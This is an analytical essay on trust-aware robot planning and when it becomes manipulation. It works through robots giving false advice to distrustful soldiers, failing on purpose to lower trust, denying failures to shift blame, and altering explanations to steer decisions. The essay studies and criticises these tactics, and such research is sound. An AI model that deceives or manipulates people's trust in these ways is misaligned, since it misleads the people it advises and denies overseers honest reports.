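The size of the bonus does not depend on how much the soldier trusts the robot or how far that trust rises. The robot earns it for advice that proves right, so it works as an honesty bonus. (The worked figures in this section are calculations from the published settings and results, except where the text credits them to a paper.)

In the building with a 90 per cent chance of a threat, false advice saves 13.2 points when the soldier has trust of one third and does the opposite of what the robot advises. But a recommendation to wear the gear will prove right nine times in ten, and a recommendation to go without it only once in ten. Honest advice therefore earns more in bonuses than false advice, by an average of 0.8 times the bonus.

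| Building | Bonus for correct advice | Average advantage to honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A robot that considered only the current building would be honest in this situation at the first or second building and give false advice from the third onwards. A robot that also considers later buildings has more reason to be honest. If trust is above 0.5, honest advice brings both the bonus and the better mission result, whereas below 0.5 the robot must choose between them. It therefore has a reason to get trust above 0.5 while the bonus is still large. Guo and colleagues found that with several buildings to go, the robot gave honest advice at most levels of trust, including some slightly below 0.5.

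The robot gives false advice again at the last building, because the bonus has almost vanished and there are no later buildings where extra trust would help. Guo and colleagues made the bonus shrink so that the robot would build trust early and concentrate on the mission later. A constant bonus would keep working to the end. At the building in the example, about 17 points would be enough to keep the robot honest with this soldier, and about 50 with a soldier who always does the opposite of what the robot advises.

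In their 2022 experiment with 45 people, Bhat and colleagues used a bonus that shrank more slowly. It was proportional to the square root of the number of houses left, so halfway through the 100 houses it was still about 70 per cent of its starting value. Every participant had a robot with this bonus, so the experiment cannot show how the bonus changed the robot's advice or people's trust.

Both bonuses reward advice that looks right afterwards, which is not always the better advice. For example, the cautious soldier who gives lost time a weight of only 0.05 should wear the gear at a building with a 30 per cent chance of a threat, although advice to do so will usually turn out wrong. If the robot shares the soldier's values, the soldier follows the disuse model, and trust is 0.5, honest advice saves 9.1 points at this building. At the start of the mission, Guo and colleagues' bonus would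 add 12.1 points to the recommendation not to wear the gear, if it depended on whether the advice matched the presence or absence of a threat, as it does in their simulation. This is more than honest advice saves, so the bonus would give the robot a reason to mislead a soldier it would otherwise have advised honestly.

### What the bonus costs

Guo and colleagues say that the trust-seeking reward builds trust without significantly sacrificing team performance. Their results support this when the soldier's trust starts at 0.67. If the robot correctly assumes reverse psychology, the reward lowers the mission score by 2 or 3 points, depending on how accurate the robot's scan is. If the robot assumes reverse psychology but the soldier uses their own judgement, the reward raises the score by 18 or 19 points.

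When trust starts at 0.33, the bonus lowers the score much more with a soldier who does the opposite of what the robot advises, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The score falls by 51 points with the inaccurate scan and 65 with the accurate one, while the bonus raises final trust from about 0.23 to 0.35. If the soldier uses their own judgement, the bonus raises the score by 41 or 46 points, because it prevents some of the false advice that the robot wrongly expected to help. The table gives the scores with the accurate scan, excluding the bonus itself.

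| Planner | Soldier inverts advice | Soldier uses own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes reverse psychology, no bonus | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Assumes reverse psychology, with bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Assumes disuse, no bonus | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

Final trust stays low with the bonus because the bonus fades too soon. Starting from totals of (50, 100), the robot needs five correct recommendations in a row to bring trust up to 0.5. An honest robot with an accurate scan has about a 24 per cent chance of doing this. By the sixth building the bonus is down to 3.8 points and trust is still below 0.5 in most missions, so false advice becomes attractive again. Final trust also varies more between missions when the bonus is used (a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.05 without it), probably because trust got past 0.5 in some missions and the robot stayed honest,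 while in others it went back to misleading the soldier.

In these low-trust missions, the bonus doesn't give the best expected score at any mix of the two kinds of soldier, so it isn't a good compromise for a designer who doesn't know how soldiers behave. It comes closest when 47 per cent of soldiers invert advice, where the planner with the bonus averages −796 and the two planners without it both average about −790. With the inaccurate scan, the gap at that mix is only about 2 points, which could be due to chance, but it grows as the mix moves away from 47 per cent in either direction. In missions that start with high trust, the bonus gives the best score at some mixes, but by 2 points at most, which could also be due to chance.

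At low trust, the bonus can therefore be justified only by the value of trust and honesty themselves. Even then, the planner that assumes disuse has an advantage, because it is honest throughout and ends with higher trust. With a soldier who inverts advice, it also loses fewer points for every 0.01 of extra trust, 4.2 compared with 5 for the planner with the bonus. Adding the bonus to the planner that assumes disuse changes almost nothing, since that robot is already honest.

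Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, say that it had remained unclear how to design such a bonus. They propose one that comes with a limit on how much mission reward it can cost. The designer gives every state of trust a value Φ, called its potential. After each step the robot receives

$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{new trust})-\Phi(\text{old trust})$$

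The robot gains when trust rises to a state with a higher potential and loses when it falls to a lower one, whereas the earlier bonus never took anything back. When the planner adds up these payments over a mission of *N* steps, with discounting, everything in between cancels. Only the potentials at the start and the end remain:

$$\gamma^{N}\,\Phi(\text{final trust})-\Phi(\text{starting trust})$$

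Guo and colleagues prove that the bonus reduces the mission reward by at most *γ<sup>N</sup>* times the change it makes in the expected final potential. With 15 buildings and a discount factor of 0.9, *γ<sup>N</sup>* is 0.21. If the potentials of any two final states differ by at most 50, the loss is at most about 10 discounted points. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, this kind of bonus raised trust with little loss in task performance.

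The same limit restricts how honest the bonus can make the robot. With the distrustful soldier who does the opposite of what the robot advises, honest advice at every building earns about 60 fewer discounted points than false advice at every building. A bonus that can never make the robot lose more than 10 points therefore cannot keep it honest throughout that mission. When honesty loses this many points, the designer has to accept either the loss or some false advice.

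### Using distrust and creating it

A robot with the reverse-psychology model may give false advice either to exploit the soldier's existing distrust or to create more. The trust-seeking reward is meant to outweigh both incentives but doesn't remove them. Other remedies remove one or both, or stop the robot from acting on them. The table shows what each remedy would do if the soldier really did the opposite of what the robot advised.

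| Remedy | Incentive to use existing distrust | Incentive to create more |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-seeking reward | Outweighed early in the mission | Outweighed early in the mission |
| Planning with the disuse model | Removed | Removed, if the robot thinks it is better informed than the soldier |
| Rule against false advice | Remains, but the robot may not act on it | Remains, but the robot may not act on it |
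| Ignoring gains made by changing trust | Remains | Removed |
| Learning the soldier's values | Remains | Remains |

Switching to the disuse model changes only the planner's prediction of how the soldier will behave. If the soldier actually does the opposite of what the robot advises, the robot will honestly recommend the gear and the soldier will leave it off. The switch also doesn't guarantee honesty, because the robot may still favour low trust if it estimates that the soldier is better informed.

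A rule against false advice doesn't depend on the planner's model of the soldier. The robot must always recommend the action it expects to be better. In the gear mission, this settles every recommendation, so the robot no longer needs to estimate trust. The scores should be close to those of the honest planner in the last row of the earlier table, with the same large loss if the soldier does the opposite of what the robot recommends. In a mission with more choices, the robot could follow the rule and still influence trust in other ways, perhaps by searching the easy buildings first or staying silent about some of them. The rule must also specify whose values determine which action is better. If the robot uses its own, it may have to recommend something the soldier considers a waste of time.

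In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a way to remove only the incentive to create distrust. They call parts of a situation "delicate" when it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. Their main example is the preferences of a content recommendation system's users. They have the system ignore any reward it would gain by changing those preferences, instead of rewarding it for good ones. The system still counts the reward that its actions bring in other ways.

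Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Their agent treats the person's position as delicate and plans as if the person will stay on the path no matter what the agent does, so pushing has no benefit and it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

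A designer could treat trust in the same way, by having the robot plan as if its advice could not change the soldier's trust. The robot would then have no reason to lower that trust. With trust at 0.52, it would no longer give false advice whose only purpose is to make the soldier easier to steer later. But with trust at one third, it would still give false advice to steer the soldier at the current building. Trust would fall as a side effect, and at the next building the robot would respond to the lower level, just as the agent takes the short path once the person is in the river.

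Farquhar and colleagues recognise this kind of limitation. Their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. In their simulation of content recommendation, the method slowed the drift in people's preferences but did not stop it, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A soldier's trust is not stable in this sense either, because every piece of wrong advice lowers it.

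The method would work better on the table-clearing robot that fails with the bottles on purpose, because a robot that ignored what it gains from lower trust would have no reason to fail. But a competent robot would also lose its reason to build trust by moving the bottles before reaching for the glass. It would then plan much like Chen and colleagues' myopic planner, which earned less reward than the trust-aware one.

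Bhat and colleagues have the robot learn the soldier's values instead of giving it a bonus for being trusted. This removes one reason for false advice, which is to please the soldier now in order to steer them later. But it doesn't help with a soldier who does the opposite of what the robot advises. Even a robot with exactly the same values as this soldier will advise against wearing the gear in order to get the soldier to put it on.

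### Helping the person judge the advice

All of these remedies change the robot's planning or restrict what it may recommend. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) instead changes the information that comes with the advice. In its experiments, people answered 30 questions with help from a simulated AI assistant. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The participants were either laypeople answering school science questions or doctors diagnosing patients from their symptoms.

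Trust affected how well the doctors used the assistant's advice. When they had first given a different answer, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The adaptive assistant kept its recommendation the same and changed only the explanation. It gave reasons why its answer might be right when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. When trust was low, the supporting reasons led people to reject correct advice 13 to 31 per cent less often, depending on the task. When trust was high, the opposing reasons led them to accept wrong advice 10 to 23 per cent less often. Final decisions became more accurate in both cases. Constant explanations were less effective, and constant supporting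 explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

People with high trust also made better decisions when they had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. For people with low trust, Srinivasan and Thomason tried a misleading message saying that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning, but this was not particularly effective.

The experiments also contain some evidence against reverse psychology. Srinivasan and Thomason report that people almost always kept their first answer when the assistant agreed with it. People who did the opposite of what a distrusted adviser said would often have switched. The paper doesn't give separate figures for people with low trust, so a few of them may have switched.

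Explanations affect the person's decision but don't change the planner's incentives. A planner that chose explanations to maximise reward could learn to mislead people with them. Even without such a planner, a supporting explanation can make a wrong answer persuasive, because the assistant argued for whatever answer it had given. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using models of trust to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

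The assistant also relied on people to report their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction alone. The best estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.51, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust. A robot on a search mission might therefore often give the wrong kind of explanation.

### How much trust is enough?

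The trust-seeking reward increases with any gain in trust, even if the soldier already trusts the robot enough. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose "trust satisficing", which means aiming for trust that is good enough for the task. The amount needed changes during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs less trust than a drone flying near civilians.

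In Webb and Hunt's framework, the team keeps estimating trust and comparing it with what the current task requires. If trust is too low, the robot can try to build or repair it. If the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, it can warn people about its limits to reduce their trust. The team can also lower the amount of trust it needs by giving a person more control. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission on when control should change hands, particularly for decisions with moral consequences.

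In the table-clearing task, a person should let the robot move the wine glass only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of success, but any chance is enough for a bottle. A satisficing robot therefore wouldn't need to build trust before moving a bottle. Before reaching for the glass, it could show the person that it is good enough or ask them to take it. A robot that drops the glass nine times in ten should ask, and then it has no reason to fail deliberately with the bottles.

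Webb and Hunt describe a framework but do not test a planner that uses it. Measuring trust during a mission would be one of the main difficulties. To avoid interrupting people with questions, they suggest inferring trust from signs such as how closely a person's movements match the robot's. In their earlier experiment with 22 people, changes in trust correlated with how closely people moved in time with the robot they used most, but they say such measures need more research.

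The possible goals lead to different behaviour even in a simple case. Suppose a person thinks the robot has an 80 per cent chance of moving the wine glass safely. The table shows what each goal would favour if the true chance were 60 per cent or 95 per cent.

| Goal | True chance 60 per cent | True chance 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise trust | Raise it as far as possible | Raise it as far as possible |
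| Seek trust with a shrinking bonus | Raise it, mainly early on | Raise it, mainly early on |
| Satisfice | Lower it or hand over the glass | Leave it alone |
| Calibrate | Lower it to 60 per cent | Raise it to 95 per cent |

If the robot succeeds 60 per cent of the time, leaving the glass to it loses 1.8 points on average, so more trust would do harm. A satisficing robot would avoid this only if it checked its own ability as well as the person's trust. If it only compared the person's 80 per cent trust with the 75 per cent threshold, it would reach for the glass. If the robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the person already has good reason to leave the glass to it, so satisficing saves the effort of raising trust further. Calibration would give the person a more accurate idea of the robot, which could matter later if the stakes changed.

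A designer could avoid picking one goal at the start by working out every policy where neither trust nor task reward can be increased without reducing the other. Guo and colleagues warn that this can take a lot of computation, and someone still has to choose one of the policies.

None of these goals, including calibration, makes the robot honest by itself. In the gear mission, the robot's judgement is right three times in four, so a robot that always advises the opposite of its own judgement is right about one time in four. A soldier with trust of 0.25 is then calibrated to the robot's advice, even though the advice is dishonest. To encourage honesty, the designer would have to compare trust with how often the robot's judgement is right, whatever it chooses to say. Even then, a soldier with trust of 0.95 would trust the robot too much, and the robot could quickly correct that by giving a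 wrong recommendation. The designer would therefore also have to restrict how the robot may lower trust, for example by having it show its limits openly, as Lee and colleagues' shopping robot did.

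## When does planning around trust become manipulation?

Guo and colleagues write that a robot with the reverse-psychology model will "manipulate" the soldier, but they mostly keep the word in quotation marks and never define it. They apply it both to recommending the opposite of what the robot wants and to driving the soldier's trust down. Chen and colleagues use the word only for picking things up. When their robot drops bottles on purpose to make a person trust it less, they say that it is calibrating trust. Which description is fair depends on what manipulation is, and neither philosophers nor AI researchers have settled that. (The worked figures in this section are calculations from the published settings, except where the text credits them to a paper.)

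### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts by whether they define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure.

In the strict sense, bypassing reason means something like the popular idea of hypnosis or subliminal advertising, and hardly anything a robot does would count. The soldier hears the advice and responds to it, and the plate-carrying robot's trick works only because the person reasons from what they see.

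A looser version treats manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits trust-aware planning much better, since people generally don't know that the robot is estimating their trust. But most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. One reply is that only the intention has to be hidden. For example, when a robot drops a bottle on purpose, a person watching can see the drop but not the reason for it.

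*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account of manipulation as the most influential one, but disputes it. The account says that a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. A planner has no views about norms, so the account has to be adapted. The nearest equivalent is a robot that acts so that a person will believe something that is false according to the robot's own model, as when it drops the bottles on purpose.

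Pressure includes nagging, or threatening to sulk if a friend makes the wrong choice. The robots that give advice or clear tables do nothing like this, but the lane-merging car that pushes in front of other drivers comes closer to pressure.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They describe manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and discuss the problems with each.

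A system has an incentive to change something about a person if the change is a way to gain reward. The gear robot has an incentive to change both the soldier's next choice and their trust. A system with such an incentive does not necessarily manipulate anyone, because it may never learn to act on the incentive.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how that behaviour will affect its objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for it. Intent is hard to establish in a language model because nobody can simply read how it represents the world. It is much easier to establish in a trust-aware planner, whose trust dynamics model, trust-behaviour model and reward are all written down. Anyone with the code can change one of them and see whether the planner's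 advice changes.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not agree. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

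Under one definition of harm they discuss, an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. Whether false advice is harmful then depends on the alternative. A distrustful soldier who does the opposite of what the robot says is better off with false advice than with an honest robot, but worse off than if they learned to ignore the robot and follow the intelligence estimate, which gives a better score over the mission.

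Carroll and colleagues also treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator does not have to create a false belief. It is also possible to mislead someone without saying anything false. For example, a person who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes.

### A test for deception

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition from earlier work by Ward and others. An agent deceives a person about a claim if the agent intentionally causes the person's decision, the person falsely believes the claim, and the agent does not believe it.

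Belief and intention in this definition depend only on behaviour. A person believes a claim if they act as though they had seen that it was true, and would have acted differently if they had seen that it was false. An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were certain anyway.

Their example is a war game in which one side is strong 90 per cent of the time and weak the rest. The opponent sees whether that side defends or retreats, but not its strength, and wants to attack only if it is weak. A weak side would rather retreat, but it cares more about avoiding an attack, so it defends. The opponent takes it for a strong side and does not attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak side would retreat, so it must be defending to prevent an attack. It therefore deceives the opponent about its strength.

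In the gear mission, the same test for intention distinguishes using distrust from creating it. A robot that uses existing distrust at the last building would have no reason to give false advice if the soldier were certain to wear the gear anyway, so it intends the soldier to wear the gear. The loss of trust is a side effect. A robot that gives false advice to create distrust would switch to honest advice if trust were certain to fall anyway, so it intends the loss of trust.

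### Five behaviours

The table applies these tests to five behaviours, assuming that nobody has told the person how the robot plans.

| Behaviour | Planned for its effect on the person? | Purpose hidden? | False belief it may leave | Who may lose by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving easy objects first | Yes | Yes | None, if the robot is also good with the glass | Nobody, if the robot is also good with the glass |
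| Failing on purpose | Yes | Yes | The robot cannot handle bottles | The person, who later does work the robot could do |
| False advice to someone who inverts it | Yes | Yes | The robot's sensors are poor | Anyone who takes the advice literally |
| Deepening distrust | Yes | Yes | The robot's sensors are poor | The soldier at the present building, and anyone who needs the robot's honest advice later |
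| Denying a failure that was the robot's fault | Yes, if a planner chose the message | Yes | Something else caused the failure | People who go on relying on the robot, and whoever takes the blame |

All five behaviours are planned and have a hidden purpose, so if manipulation required only intent and covertness, a robot that starts with the bottles would be manipulative. That definition seems too broad. A learner driver who begins on quiet roads also builds a passenger's confidence, and few people would call that manipulation.

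One possible defence is that the robot has to start with some action, and any action will affect trust. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices without forcing them, argue similarly that a surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and either will influence the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a passenger on a crowded underground train, who is bound to bump into people. If he deliberately pushes a rival for a job out of the closing doors, the crowding does not excuse him. By the same reasoning, the fact that everything a robot does affects trust does not justify whatever effect its planner chooses.

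A better defence is that the bottles are evidence: the person sees the robot do something it can do, and correctly concludes that it is competent. But this works only as far as skill with bottles predicts skill with the glass. A robot that drops the glass nine times in ten could move the same three bottles perfectly and leave the person just as confident, even though everything it showed was true, like the stories about plane crashes. If its designers rewarded it for avoiding interventions, it would have an incentive to do this.

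### Denying a failure

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, a robot whose delivery failed gave the person a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. In the denials, it said it had made no mistake and blamed the room information, or said nobody had been there to take the delivery. The table gives the estimated chance that trust was high afterwards.

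| Message after a failure | If trust was high | If trust was low |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Suppose a planner has this model and a single instruction, to keep trust high. If *b* is the probability that trust was high before the failure, denial is the best message when

$$0.88\,b > 0.74\,b + 0.10\,(1-b)$$

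which is whenever *b* is above about 0.42. Below that, the planner would choose the long explanation. It would never choose a short explanation or an apology. The model also has no variable for who was at fault, so the planner would issue the same denial whether or not it was true.

The paper recommends denial only when the robot did not make the mistake, and advises against using denial to shift blame. It also says the model will be used to develop an optimal policy for managing trust. Such a policy would need a separate rule about truthfulness, because the estimated probabilities don't supply one.

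The participants' scores show that keeping trust high was not in their interest. They earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for delivering by hand. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average, less than the 30 for delivering by hand (though this ignores the time a hand delivery took). In the model, people with high trust always send the robot on a simple delivery and average 12.5 points, while people with low trust send it 51 per cent of the time and average 21.1.

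A successful denial therefore keeps people relying on a robot that lowers their score. If the planner's goal were the delivery score instead, it would usually have the robot apologise to a trusting person, because an apology lowers trust the most. The apology might be true, but the robot would be making it to lower the person's trust, not because it owed them one.

These figures come from only 16 people, and the difference between 0.88 and 0.83 may not appear in a larger study. Each trial introduced a robot with a different name, so no participant heard the same robot deny repeated failures. The model also has no event for a person discovering that a denial was false, so a planner that used it would not account for that risk.

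### Is false advice to a distrustful soldier a code?

Giving false advice to a soldier who does the opposite is the hardest of the five cases, because it may well make the soldier safer. With trust of one third and a 90 per cent chance of a gunman, a soldier who receives honest advice has a 60 per cent chance of facing a gunman without the gear. False advice cuts that to 30 per cent. A designer who insists on honesty therefore has to accept twice the risk to the soldier, at least if the reverse-psychology model is right.

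One can also argue that the advice is not really false. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis argued that signals get their meaning from conventions that sender and receiver both follow and expect each other to follow. If the robot and the soldier both expect "go without the gear" to mean "wear it", the words work as a code and mislead nobody. Similarly, in a 2009 experimental study of deception, the economist Matthias Sutter argued that a true message can be deceptive if the sender chooses it expecting the receiver not to believe it. On both views, whether a message is deceptive depends on how the sender expects the receiver to take it.

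The definition Sahbane and colleagues use partly supports this argument. A soldier who does the opposite of what the robot advises and puts the gear on is acting as though there were a threat, and there usually is one. A soldier who takes the advice literally has a false belief, but is not doing what the robot intended. The robot does not clearly deceive the soldier about the threat in either case.

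The robot may still deceive the soldier about its sensors. Suppose the soldier does the opposite of what the robot advises because they think its scan is usually wrong. That belief is false and the robot's own model contradicts it, yet the robot relies on the belief to get the soldier to put on the gear. This meets every condition of the definition.

The comparison with a code also fails in this mission because the soldier has not agreed to a code and does not know one exists. Someone who knew the code would decode every message correctly, but this soldier takes one message in three literally. At the building in the example, not knowing the code raises the expected cost from 59.9 to 73.1. The meaning of the advice also reverses when the robot's estimate of trust crosses a point near 0.5, and the soldier cannot see that estimate.

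Other people can't easily check the purpose of the robot's recommendation either. An officer reading the mission log would find that the robot recommended no gear at a building it had estimated was 90 per cent likely to be dangerous. To recognise this as a warning, the officer would need the robot's trust-behaviour model and its estimate of the soldier's trust at that moment.

False advice can also harm bystanders. Suppose a second soldier hears the same advice over the radio, has trust of 0.8, and uses their own judgement when not following the robot. The false advice leaves this soldier 31.8 points worse off than honest advice would, more than twice the 13.2 points the first soldier gains from it. The first soldier is harmed in the same way if their behaviour changes, or if the planner misjudged it from the start. The human experiments give little reason to think that automatic inversion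 is common.

The case for false advice is therefore strongest when only one person can hear the robot and that person reliably does the opposite of what it says, which is rare. Even then, the robot's method is dishonest, although it benefits the soldier.

### Does it matter where trust ends up?

Planning around trust seems to become manipulation when it makes a person's trust less calibrated, moving it away from the robot's real ability rather than towards it. Chen and colleagues defend having the robot fail deliberately on roughly these grounds, since a person who trusts it with the glass is badly mistaken.

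But the robot has more than one ability. Suppose it drops the glass 90 per cent of the time but never drops anything else, and a person thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of success with every object. Its true average success rate over the five objects is 82 per cent, so on average this person is almost perfectly calibrated. Suppose the deliberate failures then lower the person's estimate to 50 per cent for every object.

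| Object | True chance | Error at 80 per cent | Error at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 10 per cent | 70 points | 40 points |
| Each of the other four | 100 per cent | 20 points | 50 points |
| Total for all five | | 150 points | 240 points |

The person now has a more accurate idea of how the robot will handle the glass, but a less accurate idea of what the robot can do overall. Whether that counts as better calibration depends on how the errors are weighted. If each error is weighted by the difference in points between success and failure (12 for the glass, 6 for the can and 0.3 for a bottle in this version of the task), the total falls from 9.8 to 8.3 and the deliberate failures pass the test. The false belief about bottles also does no harm at this table, because the bottles are gone by the time the robot reaches for the glass. At the next table, though, it may lead the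 person to take over jobs that the robot could have done.

Whether trust is calibrated also does not depend on how the robot changed the person's mind. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) say that "justified trust" must match the robot's ability and that the robot must also communicate enough for people to understand its behaviour. A person who thinks the bottles slipped does not understand what the robot was doing, even if their caution about the glass is sensible. The robot could have met both requirements by asking for help with the glass.

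False advice fails in the same way, because a soldier whose distrust matches the advice still doesn't know how good the robot's own judgement is. This also matters outside the mission, where the soldier might report the sensors as faulty or ignore a genuine alarm from the robot.

### Whose goals count?

The argument that the soldier ends up better off assumes that the planner's reward describes what the soldier wants. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. The gear robot's main objective, a quick and safe search, is hardly hidden, and most soldiers would share it. The robot's false advice is therefore manipulation only if the definition also covers intermediate aims, such as keeping the soldier's trust low.

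But the designers chose how to weigh health against time in the gear mission, and Chen and colleagues also set their rewards by hand. For the soldier who gives lost time a weight of 0.5, the gear is never worth the delay. At the building with a 90 per cent chance of a threat, false advice that saves 13.2 points by the designers' weights leaves this soldier 11.5 points worse off by their own, so the robot has tricked the soldier into doing what other people think is good for them.

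An experiment with AI advisers shows how easily the same method can serve a different goal. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, first collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks: guessing someone's income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, spotting biased text and spotting toxic text. An AI system gave each person a recommendation and an explanation, which scored how much each piece of information had contributed to the recommendation. Li and Yin then trained models on these decisions to predict what people would decide when given a particular recommendation and explanation. The models were right 65 to 79 per cent of the time.

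They then used the models in reverse, picking a target decision for each case and searching for the contribution scores most likely to produce it. The scores still had to support the AI's recommendation. In one version, the targets were discriminatory, such as a high income for every man and a low one for every woman in the income task. In the other, the targets combined human and AI judgement, which generally did better than either alone.

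In three of the four tasks, new participants who saw the discriminatory explanations made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw standard explanations. Those who saw the helpful explanations made significantly more accurate decisions, also in three of the four tasks. People rated both kinds of altered explanation about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. This suggests that they noticed nothing, but the evidence is only indirect because people may have doubts that such ratings do not capture.

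The helpful explanations are the closest experimental parallel to false advice that keeps a soldier safe. They improved people's decisions but did not describe how the AI had reached its recommendation, which is the purpose of an explanation. Both versions in this experiment were covert and deceived people about the AI's reasons, but only one was harmful. The experiment also shows that a person's failure to object is poor evidence that the influence is harmless.

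### Would consent or disclosure settle it?

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) reports that study participants were more or less open to deception for the greater good, especially by a robot teammate. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) suggests that a robot might tell a white lie when the full explanation would take a person too long to process. Both works compare the robot to a doctor who withholds information or gives a placebo.

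The comparison also raises the main difficulty, which is consent. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* asks what the patient is consenting to if the doctor will not tell the whole truth. A soldier could agree before the mission that the robot may give false advice when it expects this to keep them safer. The soldier would then be consenting to a general policy, as people in a drug trial do when they agree that they may receive a placebo. This consent would not cover the second soldier on the radio, and it would be meaningful for the first only if they knew whose values define "safer" and how often the robot would give false advice.

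A soldier who consented to a policy would also know that some of the robot's advice is deliberately false, and would have a reason to doubt the honest advice too. The planner's trust-behaviour model may then no longer fit the soldier's behaviour.

This suggests asking whether each behaviour would still work if the person knew about it. A robot could announce that it is starting with the bottles to show what it can do, and its successes would be just as real. Denial would stop working if the robot admitted the failure was its fault. Admitting to dropping the bottles on purpose would correct the false belief that the tactic depends on. Telling a soldier that the robot is trying to lower their trust would reveal that its sensors are better than its advice.

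If an influence would stop working once the person knew about it, that is a strong sign of manipulation, because the influence depends on the person's ignorance. But an influence that still works after disclosure is not necessarily acceptable. Nagging works even when people know about it, and so do the bluffs of the car that tells drivers its rule for signalling at junctions.

If the robot explained its code to the soldier who distrusts everything it says and inverts its advice, the soldier might not believe the explanation. Someone the soldier trusts, such as a commanding officer, would have to explain it. The soldier could then decode the advice correctly every time. But an officer that credible could instead tell the soldier that the scan is reliable, and the robot would no longer need a code.
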